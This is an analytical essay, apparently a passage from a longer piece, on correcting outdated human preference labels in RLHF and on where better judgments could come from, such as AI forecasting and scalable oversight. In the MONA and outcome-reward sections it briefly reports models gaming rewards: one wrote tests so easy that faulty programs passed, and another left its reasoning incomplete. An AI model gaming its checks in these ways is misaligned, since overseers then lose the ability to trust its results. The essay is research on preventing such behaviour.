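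Many weighting methods multiply each label's influence on training. Halving the influence of every label in this comparison would make other comparisons count for relatively more, but the target gap would stay at 1.39 because 80% of the labels would still favour A. To change the target, the developer has to weight evaluators differently, and the difference has to be large for B to win. If r is 0.3 and each outdated label counts for a tenth as much as an informed one, A still wins, with a gap of +0.18. B wins only if an outdated label counts for less than about 5% of an informed one.

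Treating outdated evaluators as careless ones can be worse than making no correction. Suppose the developer assumes that 30% of evaluators chose at random. The equation becomes 0.8 = 0.7·σ(g) + 0.15, and the gap rises to 2.56. The developer would conclude that informed people favour A even more strongly than the raw labels indicate.

### Experiments with weighted labels

*REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that extends the coin-tossing assumption to any number of options. The method treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a random guess, and estimates each annotator's expertise during training using only the record of who gave which label. One test used crowdworkers' labels of whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. The researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with a set of reference answers and the 150 who agreed least. With one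 label per comment, a model trained this way was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training.

Across three datasets with annotators whose quality varied widely, the method beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 percentage points on average. On a fourth dataset, where trained annotators were all about equally good, it made almost no difference.

In other tests, one simulated annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. When their wrong answers were random, the method raised a medium-sized model's accuracy by 10.5 points on average. When each annotator had its own habitual mistake, the gain fell to 5.1 points. Even that was an easier test than stale judgment, because evaluators with the same outdated belief make the same mistake.

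Dawid and Skene's method did badly when all three simulated annotators labelled every question, because the two bad ones outvoted the good one. On one set of four-option questions, a model trained on the method's output answered 19.4% correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing. Ordinary training reached 44.9% accuracy, and the new method reached 56.6%.

Preference labels are harder for the new method because annotators usually choose between only two options. On the simulated dataset with two options, it gave annotators who were right 90% of the time expertise scores between 0.28 and 0.44. It still ranked them above the others, and the trained model's accuracy improved. But Ghiasvand and colleagues advise using such scores to decide how much to trust someone, not as calibrated estimates of accuracy. A developer who used one of these scores as r could easily end up on the wrong side of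 one third.

The basic method also gives each annotator a single score for all questions. The researchers tested a version with a separate score for each subject, which is closer to a competence map. When each of three simulated annotators was reliable on only one subject, this version raised the largest model's accuracy from 48.7% to 60.4% in the most favourable case. Someone still has to sort the questions by subject, and forecasting questions by time horizon as well.

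In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) combine Dawid and Skene's estimates with a weight that depends on agreement. If all annotators seem equally reliable, a unanimous vote gets a weight of about 0.88 and a 3-to-2 vote about 0.51. They trained a model directly on 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators, without a separate reward model. On a benchmark of difficult requests, its win rate against an older version of GPT-4 rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other comparisons also showed gains, but a few showed small losses.

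Weighting by agreement is risky when a belief goes out of date, because the mistaken majority has the most influence while few evaluators have noticed the mistake. While 95% of evaluators still held the old view of AI, this formula would give their comparison a weight of about 0.81. Once enough of them had changed their minds to reduce the majority to 80%, the weight would fall to about 0.64.

Other methods have much the same weakness. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as a weight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* suggests weighting people by how consistently they answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Either method could give a high weight to an evaluator who, like most of her colleagues, has held the same outdated belief for years.

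### What dropping labels leaves behind

A developer who can't estimate r could drop every label beyond an evaluator's competence boundary. For the evaluator with the competence map, that would remove her labels about AI abilities up to five years ahead, including the one from early 2025.

If the stale labels were dropped, the reward model would still score answers about the future of AI, using what it had learned from other subjects. If evaluators preferred the more cautious of two answers 70% of the time on those subjects, the model might carry over a score gap of 0.85 in favour of A. Dropping the labels would then remove less than half of the original gap.

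Huang and colleagues compared their weighting method with removing the labels that annotators marked as least confident. Removal raised the win rate on difficult requests from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half the gain from weighting, and an annotator's confidence is a poor guide to whether a label is stale. But the weighting method also drops labels, because it leaves out any pair that it classes as a tie. It classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% for a plain combination of the votes.

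Dropping whole subjects also discards the labels of people who had kept up. If r is 0.3, that is three labels in ten, and the developer needs these most. The discarded labels also contain information about values, such as whether people want an answer to admit uncertainty, and that information may still be just as valid.

Human feedback can be useful even when an AI judge fails to detect the benefit. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked a larger and a smaller AI model to improve flawed answers with and without a user's comments. In real conversations, the comments raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller. A stronger AI model then compared the two versions in cases where only the one written with the user's comment had fixed the problem. It preferred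 the corrected version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

The figures from real conversations are uncertain because the automated check for whether a problem had been fixed agreed poorly with a human annotator. The check was much more reliable in a second experiment, where the researchers had planted the errors. In that experiment, the judge chose the corrected version 55% of the time for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The errors were in existing facts and code, not forecasts. Still, a developer who let an AI judge decide which labels to drop could discard many labels that contained something the judge had missed.

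Removing every mistaken label wouldn't guarantee an honest system either. By Friedl and colleagues' second theorem, a system may learn to predict the evaluator even when the feedback is perfect.

### Recovering values from mistaken labels

A label based on a false belief can still reveal what an annotator values if the developer knows what the annotator believed. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula to account for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match her real preferences. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting models gave more weight to factual accuracy than models produced by existing methods.

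Lang and Forré work out when a developer can recover an evaluator's values from ratings that rest on mistaken beliefs. Given what the evaluator believed about each item's features, the developer looks for the values that would explain her ratings, then applies those values to the features each item actually has.

Their simplest example has no false beliefs. A child called Alice rates four stories:

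| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Let n be the value she places on non-linear storytelling and m the value she places on moral lessons. Story 2 gives n + m = 1 and story 4 gives 3n + 2m = 4, so n is 2 and m is −1. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives +1 for scariness. These four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story with known features.

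In another example, someone rates four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one has a security flaw. Because she never believes she is looking at a flaw, the developer can't infer from her ratings how much she dislikes flaws. Even a reward that favours security flaws would fit them. By adding one piece of code whose flaw she does notice, the developer can measure her dislike and then correct her rating of the piece she misread, even though she still hasn't seen what is wrong with it.

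More generally, a developer can recover the values if the feature list of every possible answer is a weighted sum of the lists the evaluator believed she was rating. She may be wrong about many items, but every feature that matters has to appear in her beliefs in enough different combinations. Prior knowledge can make up for missing combinations. If the developer knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons just as strongly, Alice's third rating would be unnecessary. Without enough variety or prior knowledge, several sets of values fit the ratings equally well, which Lang and Forré call ambiguity.

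The same method applies to the Millennium Prize labels. Suppose evaluators care about two things, whether a forecast is well-founded, with value w, and whether it is cautious, with value c. They thought that A was both and B was neither, so their gap of 1.39 equals w + c. In fact B was the well-founded forecast, so the gap they would have wanted is c − w. One equation can't determine two values. But suppose the same evaluators also compared cautious and bold answers on subjects they understood, where both answers were equally well-founded. That comparison gives c:

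| Preferred the cautious answer on familiar subjects | c | w | Corrected gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.98 | −0.58 |
| 67% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0 | +1.39 |

The correction reverses the labels in the top row, where the evaluators cared only about good forecasts, but leaves them unchanged in the bottom row, where the evaluators liked caution for its own sake.

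The correction depends on the beliefs that the developer attributes to the evaluators. If they had known that B was better founded and chosen A anyway, their gap of 1.39 would already equal c − w, and correcting it would be a mistake. The calculation also assumes that values simply add up and that every evaluator held the same beliefs, which is seldom true of real groups.

In practice, nobody can list every feature that matters to an evaluator, so Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a capable AI model instead. A second version of the model would stand in for the evaluator's understanding. It could be prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from an earlier, less capable stage of training. The developer would fit the labels to the second model's representations, then apply the resulting values to the first model's. For stale judgment, a model trained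 only on text from before 2023 might work as the second model. Lang and Forré call imitating the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it. A model that gives human-like answers may not represent the world as a human does.

### Asking what someone would want

If the evaluators are still available, the developer can avoid guessing what they believed by asking them a conditional question, such as "Suppose well-informed forecasters gave AI a 40% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Which answer would you want people to get?" If 70% now chose B, the gap would be ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85.

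Asking the question again with a 1% chance would help separate forecasts from values. An evaluator who switches from B to A was relying on the forecast. One who chooses A both times probably values caution for its own sake, and the developer has no reason to correct that choice.

Conditional questions also help with labels that contain no explicit forecast. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue, so their preference can reverse if they expect it to go badly. An evaluator with an outdated view of AI might reject a promising half-finished proof because she assumes the system will get stuck. The developer could ask her which attempt she would want the system to continue if it could finish either one.

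However, people may not take the premise seriously, or may be bad at predicting what they would want in a world they think is unlikely. The wording can also push them towards an answer. Replacing the 40% with 99%, for example, would get more votes for B. But evaluators can see the premise and object to it, whereas they would probably never learn which beliefs a developer had attributed to them.

Conditional answers can also make reinterpretation more reliable. Lang and Forré allow for feedback on invented situations, so a few questions with different premises could supply the variety that the old labels lack.

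| Method | What it needs | When it fails | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Who gave each label, and an estimate of r | Evaluators share a mistake, or r is slightly wrong | Choose r to get the desired gap |
| Dropping | Each evaluator's competence boundary | The remaining labels have the same bias | Call unwelcome labels incompetent |
| Reinterpreting | What evaluators believed, and enough variety in those beliefs | The developer is wrong about their beliefs | Attribute a belief that reverses the label |
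| Conditional questions | New answers from evaluators | People can't or won't imagine the premise | Write a loaded premise |

I would start with conditional questions wherever the evaluators can still answer them, because these questions need the fewest hidden assumptions. For older labels, reweighting is reasonable if every plausible value of r leads to the same preference. If plausible values lead to different preferences, dropping the labels is safer, provided the developer checks how the reward model scores answers on that subject afterward. Reinterpretation could eventually preserve more information than the other methods, but for now it is better suited to finding labels to recheck than to reversing them automatically.

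### Who sets r

Choosing r is partly a statistical task and partly a decision about whose judgment counts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes treating labels as evidence about a question from treating them as an exercise of authority over it. DeepMind's researchers seemed to want evidence when they asked annotators whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on financial advice. When labels are evidence, it makes sense to give more weight to people who know more. When labels settle what a system ought to value, a low r in effect gives some people less of a vote, and a poor record of forecasting AI can't justify that.

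Even for forecasts, the people who set r may have an interest in the result. A company that sells AI might prefer a system that gives optimistic answers about AI, and by assuming r = 0.2 instead of 0.5 it could turn a preference for A into a strong preference for B. Evaluators have an interest too, since few people want their work to count for less.

The AI system is a poor choice to set r for a different reason. It would tend to misjudge evaluators on the questions where it most needed their help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a model was worse at judging corrections to problems it couldn't fix without help. It recognised the corrected answer 72% of the time on those problems, compared with 88% on problems it could fix alone.

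Ideally, someone outside the training team would estimate r from test questions before anyone calculates how it affects the gap. The developer should then record the estimate, the evidence for it, the subject and horizon it covers, its date and who approved it. This would be a considerable change from current practice. Jafari and colleagues cite a review which found that most major RLHF papers don't even report how often annotators agreed with each other.

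Evaluators should also be able to use the record to challenge the estimate. Someone whose forecasts have improved since 2025 could ask for a new test, and if she passed, the developer could restore the weight of her recent labels, as long as it had kept the originals. The record should give a range for r rather than a single number. If test questions show only that r lies between 0.25 and 0.45, the gap could be from −0.62 to +0.48, and the developer should record that it can't tell from the labels which answer informed evaluators prefer.

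## Where better judgments could come from

If a developer discards the early-2025 label about the Millennium Prize problems, the reward model still has to score answers about them. The developer can ask people again, wait to see what happens, ask about a nearer milestone, or use AI systems to assist human evaluators or to act as judges.

### Fresh labels and expiry dates

The simplest replacement for an old label is a new one from someone who knows what has changed. The forecasting writer de Neufville (2026) revised his own judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He still thinks that was probably true at the time, but by August 2026 he considered AI systems close to top human performance. A label that recorded his 2025 view would have stayed accurate for perhaps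 a year.

A developer can plan for this by giving each label an expiry date. After that date, the developer doesn't train on the label until an evaluator has seen the pair of answers again, read a short briefing on what has changed, and kept, reversed or withdrawn her choice. Labels about cooking could last for many years, but labels about AI need a shorter interval, which the developer can set by measuring how quickly they go out of date.

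Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels about AI. A well-informed panel checks a random 200 of them when they are new and agrees with 90%. A year later, the panel checks another 200 and agrees with 78%. The labels are therefore going out of date at about 12 percentage points a year, or 100 labels a month. Let C be the cost of reviewing the whole set, d the number of labels that go out of date each month, and h the monthly harm from training on one outdated label. If the developer reviews the set every T months, the number of outdated labels climbs from zero to dT between reviews and averages dT/2. The average monthly cost is

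C/T + h·d·T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2C/(h·d)). If a review costs $20,000 and h is $5, the best interval is about nine months:

| Months between reviews | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly cost of outdated labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,667 | $750 | $7,417 |
| 9 | $2,222 | $2,250 | $4,472 |
| 18 | $1,111 | $4,500 | $5,611 |
| 36 | $556 | $9,000 | $9,556 |

With samples of 200, the true rate of decay could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 19 points a year. The best interval varies less than the rate because it depends on the rate's square root. It is about 14 months at 5 points a year and about seven months at 19. The figure for h is harder to defend, since nobody knows how much harm an outdated forecast about AI does.

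The formula also assumes that labels go out of date at a steady rate. But a sudden change, such as a new result, can make many labels out of date on the same day, as happened to labels about the Millennium Prize problems on 8 September 2026. A developer therefore also needs to review a subject early if such a result appears or an evaluator's drift alarm goes off.

Asking evaluators again achieves little if they have learned nothing since. A developer can retrain them with recent results and their own past errors, then test them on questions that have just resolved. News alone can also help a lot. For example, the AI Digest's respondents raised their FrontierMath forecasts within weeks of OpenAI's o3 announcement.

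Evaluators can also learn from each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and then revise their scores. Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, close to chance. Afterwards, preferences held with strong confidence matched 68% of the time, but that figure comes from only 65 comparisons. Across all levels of confidence, agreement after discussion was only 49%, so discussion alone wasn't enough.

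Some disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and conversation is a good way to correct that. It can also spread up-to-date knowledge, but only if one of the participants has it. If both researchers hold the same outdated belief, discussing it will probably make them more confident in it. Even a perfectly briefed evaluator knows only what had happened by the day of the briefing, and she still assumes that today's patterns will last when she forecasts 2040.

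### Learning from questions that have resolved

Events can supply labels that don't depend on anyone's opinion. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), a model reads only what was available on a certain date and writes four separate forecasts of the same event. Once the outcome is known, each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the reasoning behind the higher-scoring forecasts.

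If the forecasts are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% and the event happens, they score −1.61, −0.92, −0.51 and −0.22. The average is about −0.81, so training discourages the two lower forecasts and encourages the two higher ones, especially the 80%. A single event can reward overconfidence, but over many events a model scores highest by stating the true probabilities.

*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a fairly small model on more than 2,100 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searched for its own evidence and was rewarded based on its Brier score. Training improved its calibration by 30% to 40% and reduced its searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt. On 265 questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 0.256. That gap is far too small to show which model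 forecasts better, but the trained model cost only about 5% as much to run.

Nearly all of this training concerns the very near future. The forecasts in *AlphaBet* (2026) had a median horizon of eight days in training and six in testing. The questions written for *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) resolved within three to seven days. With week-long questions, a developer can learn from 52 rounds of outcomes in a year. A five-year forecast made in December 2026 won't produce a reward until December 2031, when the model that made it will probably be long out of use.

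One way to avoid the wait is to use old questions, such as what would happen between 2021 and 2026, and hide everything published after 2021. But the model's training text may already contain the answers. The main model in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has no official end date for its training text. When the researchers asked the model for the date, it usually gave October 2023 or June 2024, although its makers released it in April 2025. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.20 on questions it really forecasts, but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the questions. Its overall score will be 0.16, which looks like a large improvement in forecasting but comes entirely from memorization.

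Search tools can leak answers too, for example through an old news page with a newer headline in the margin. Afifi and colleagues therefore filtered what the model could find. The safest test uses events that haven't happened yet. For *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, the researchers finished training by 25 August 2026 and drew the test's market questions from markets that opened on or after 31 August.

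Even without leaks, the questions that resolve first can be a biased sample. Suppose a developer collects 100 questions of the form "Will this happen by the end of 2030?" Forty of the events will happen, ten in each year from 2027 to 2030. At the end of 2027, ten questions have resolved, all to yes, because a question can't resolve to no until its deadline passes. A model trained on those ten will learn to predict yes every time, although the correct answer is yes for only 40 of the 100 questions. The developer can prevent this by leaving out every question until its deadline has passed, but that again means a long wait.

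It isn't clear how far skill at week-long questions carries over to longer ones. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* gives some reason for doubt, because its model, trained on 52,000 open-ended questions, also needed 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to do well on that format. If skill doesn't carry over fully from one format to another, a developer shouldn't assume that it carries over from questions about next week to questions about the next decade.

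Models can also exploit outcome-based rewards during training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to predict which of two research ideas would work better. When the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning alone, it consistently exploited the reward and left its reasoning incomplete, so they had to train it on examples of complete reasoning before reinforcement learning.

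Despite these problems, resolved events have an advantage that is hard to get elsewhere, because an evaluator's outdated belief can't change whether they happened. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as it depends less on independent evidence. But resolved events can't show what would have happened if a foundation had rejected a plan it approved, and the model can't learn from a disaster that ends the training programme.

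### Approving one step at a time

An evaluator who can't judge a distant outcome may still be able to judge the next step towards it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system gets credit for an early step if that step leads to a reward much later, so it can learn long strategies that its evaluators don't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed an alternative in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Under MONA, the system gets credit for a step only through the reward and approval given at the time. The evaluator considers where the step is likely to lead when deciding whether to approve it.

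In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so easy that faulty programs could pass them. MONA removed that incentive by basing the reward for writing tests on whether the tests themselves were approved, rather than on whether the program later passed them.

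This protects against strategies that the evaluator hasn't noticed, but it doesn't correct her forecasts. For example, the foundation's evaluator might have to approve either one year of work by hand on the Navier-Stokes problem or one year of helping mathematicians understand machine-made proofs. She thinks the work by hand has a 60% chance of leading to something worth 10, and that the other project will certainly be worth 4, so she scores the steps at 6 and 4 and approves the work by hand. If the true chance is 10%, the work by hand should have scored only 1, and she has approved the worse step.

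Her outdated belief about machines has affected her approval even though she was asked about only one year. She can't avoid this by ignoring the future, since a year of unfinished mathematics has little value apart from what it leads to. The shorter step does limit the damage, because the foundation has committed one year's money instead of ten and she can change her mind when she has new information.

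Smaller steps don't help much if the first one can't be undone. They also rule out some good plans, because a system trained this way won't learn a strategy whose early steps look pointless to the evaluator. In early 2025, an evaluator might have refused to approve the first step of a machine's attempt to solve a Millennium Prize problem because she expected the attempt to fail.

### Evaluators with AI assistance

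By 2016, Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, had written a post called *Adequate oversight* about how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. Researchers now call this problem scalable oversight. Many of their proposals let an evaluator use AI to check AI. A system might list the weak points in an answer, look up its sources, or argue for each side while the evaluator judges the debate. A developer can also send each question to a person or an AI system, depending on which has the better record on that kind of question.

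Both approaches depend on people and AI systems having different strengths. However, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the people were less accurate.

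Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier study in which people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. On general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 5.6 messages in conversations that ended in a wrong answer and 4.5 in those that ended in a right one. Careful cross-examination therefore doesn't seem to explain the success. People may simply have answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't.

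Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model has a 60% chance of being right on each question. If she guesses on the rest and half her guesses are right, she scores 70% alone. If she instead copies the model whenever she doesn't know, she scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76%, which is better than either of them alone. But she hasn't checked any of the answers she copied, so she provides no oversight on the questions where she needs help. If her knowledge has gone stale, she might still feel sure about the same 40% of questions but be right on only half of them. If she still copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 56%, below the model's own 60%, because she overrules it on questions where she is now less accurate than it is.

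In an experiment with 192 people, Recchia and colleagues found that participants who could talk to a model were right 69% of the time, while the model alone was right 75%. Participants who also read the model's arguments for both possible answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate, but these produced no overall advantage. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

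These experiments used old models and very simple forms of help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested longer debates, with judges who answered questions about a text they couldn't read in full. The judges were right 84% of the time when two experts debated, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Debate can evidently help some judges, but these experts could quote from a text that contained the answer.

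An assistant can tell an evaluator what AI systems have done since she last looked, which may be what she needs most, and she can check those facts. She can't check a forecast about 2040 in the same way, because there are no sources from 2040 yet. If the system that writes her briefing later trains on her label, it could also learn which briefings lead to favourable labels. Using a different system for the briefing would reduce that risk, as would letting her see what the briefing left out.

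### Letting AI systems make the forecasts

A developer could take forecasts directly from an AI system instead of relying on a human evaluator. The case for this has become strong for short-range questions. In the summer of 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

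The gap between the professionals and the bots fell from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. Metaculus's 95% range for the spring result runs from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. The teams may not be exactly equal, but a developer would lose little accuracy by using the bots on questions like these.

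The developer's choice of bots matters. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots was 12 points behind the professionals. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, although the professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in another contest, the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

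The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters by July 2026 on ForecastBench, a test the institute runs. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disagrees. Its *Not So Fast* objects that many of the test's questions resemble "Will Messi score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup?", which a sports database can settle, and that some systems may be copying market prices. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

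Copying the market is a sensible way to forecast next month's events, but it gives a developer no new information and can't be done where no market exists. Metaculus's comparisons are limited too, because even the longest forecasts looked only a few months ahead. The bots in the spring tournament forecast 297 questions that would resolve between January and May 2026, according to Metaculus.

There is much less evidence on the kinds of forecast that plans depend on, such as answers to conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else happens first. The blogger Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions in about late 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional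 questions, but were unwilling to guess how the systems compared with an average smart person.

Many decisions also need a causal forecast. If a foundation funds only programmes that already look promising, those programmes may be likely to succeed even if the money makes no difference. To approve a plan, an evaluator needs to know what the money would change. The institute is studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, alter one thing and play on. This gives them something close to the true effect of the change, although the real world is harder to forecast than a game.

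AI progress may be the hardest subject to forecast. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published its proof for one of those problems, Navier-Stokes. A developer who had replaced the evaluator's label with that summer's best AI forecast might still have trained the system to give the cautious answer. One miss at 5% proves little, and some experts doubt that forecasts of AI have any special problem, but Alexander says forecasters have made similar underestimates every year. AI forecasters draw on the same articles and market prices as people do, so their forecasts may well be outdated in the same way.

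None of these forecasts can replace a label that expressed a value. A system may predict very accurately what people would prefer, but the developer still has to ask them to find out whether the prediction is right.

### When experts' opinions are the standard

Some judgments combine long-range forecasts with choices about what is worth doing. Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether AI systems can make one such judgment, namely which of two AI safety proposals is better. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI system, with four researchers rating each proposal from 1 to 5. The final test contains 92 pairs in which a researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

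The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Other researchers did so an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus ten percentage points, so even 60% is only narrowly better than guessing. Two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it in a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*).

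Some of the models' difficulty had little to do with judging research. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. On 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 matched the researchers 69% of the time.

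A larger problem is that the researchers' opinions serve as the correct answers. Baig and colleagues chose this standard because safety research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and nobody can check those forecasts yet. The 77% figure therefore measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. Suppose an outdated belief led them to prefer the worse proposal in 20 of the 92 pairs. A judge who was right about every pair would score 78%, while one who made only the same mistakes as the researchers would score 100%. Training a system to do better on TASTE would then teach it to reproduce the outdated belief. A score below chance is just as hard to interpret, because it could come from poor judgment, a bias in how the model reads the pairs, bad luck, or knowledge the researchers lacked.

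Other tests use later events instead of experts' labels. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models only the literature available in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the scientists but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This standard is more current than an old label, but it still favors proposals that match human choices, so one that was three years ahead of its field would score badly. However, experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper, which suggests that few proposals were that far ahead.

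Experiments could provide a standard that depends less on opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' taste in experimental research with that of human experts. A low score on TASTE doesn't show that a model is weak at other work. Baig and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on it, although they were among the best models on general tests of how well AI systems carry out tasks.

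An experiment can check a judgment only if it finishes soon enough for someone to see the result. Developers can't run that kind of test on a proposal for controlling AI systems that don't exist yet. They may be able to test the proposal's first steps on current systems, but they have to rely on somebody's forecast for the rest.
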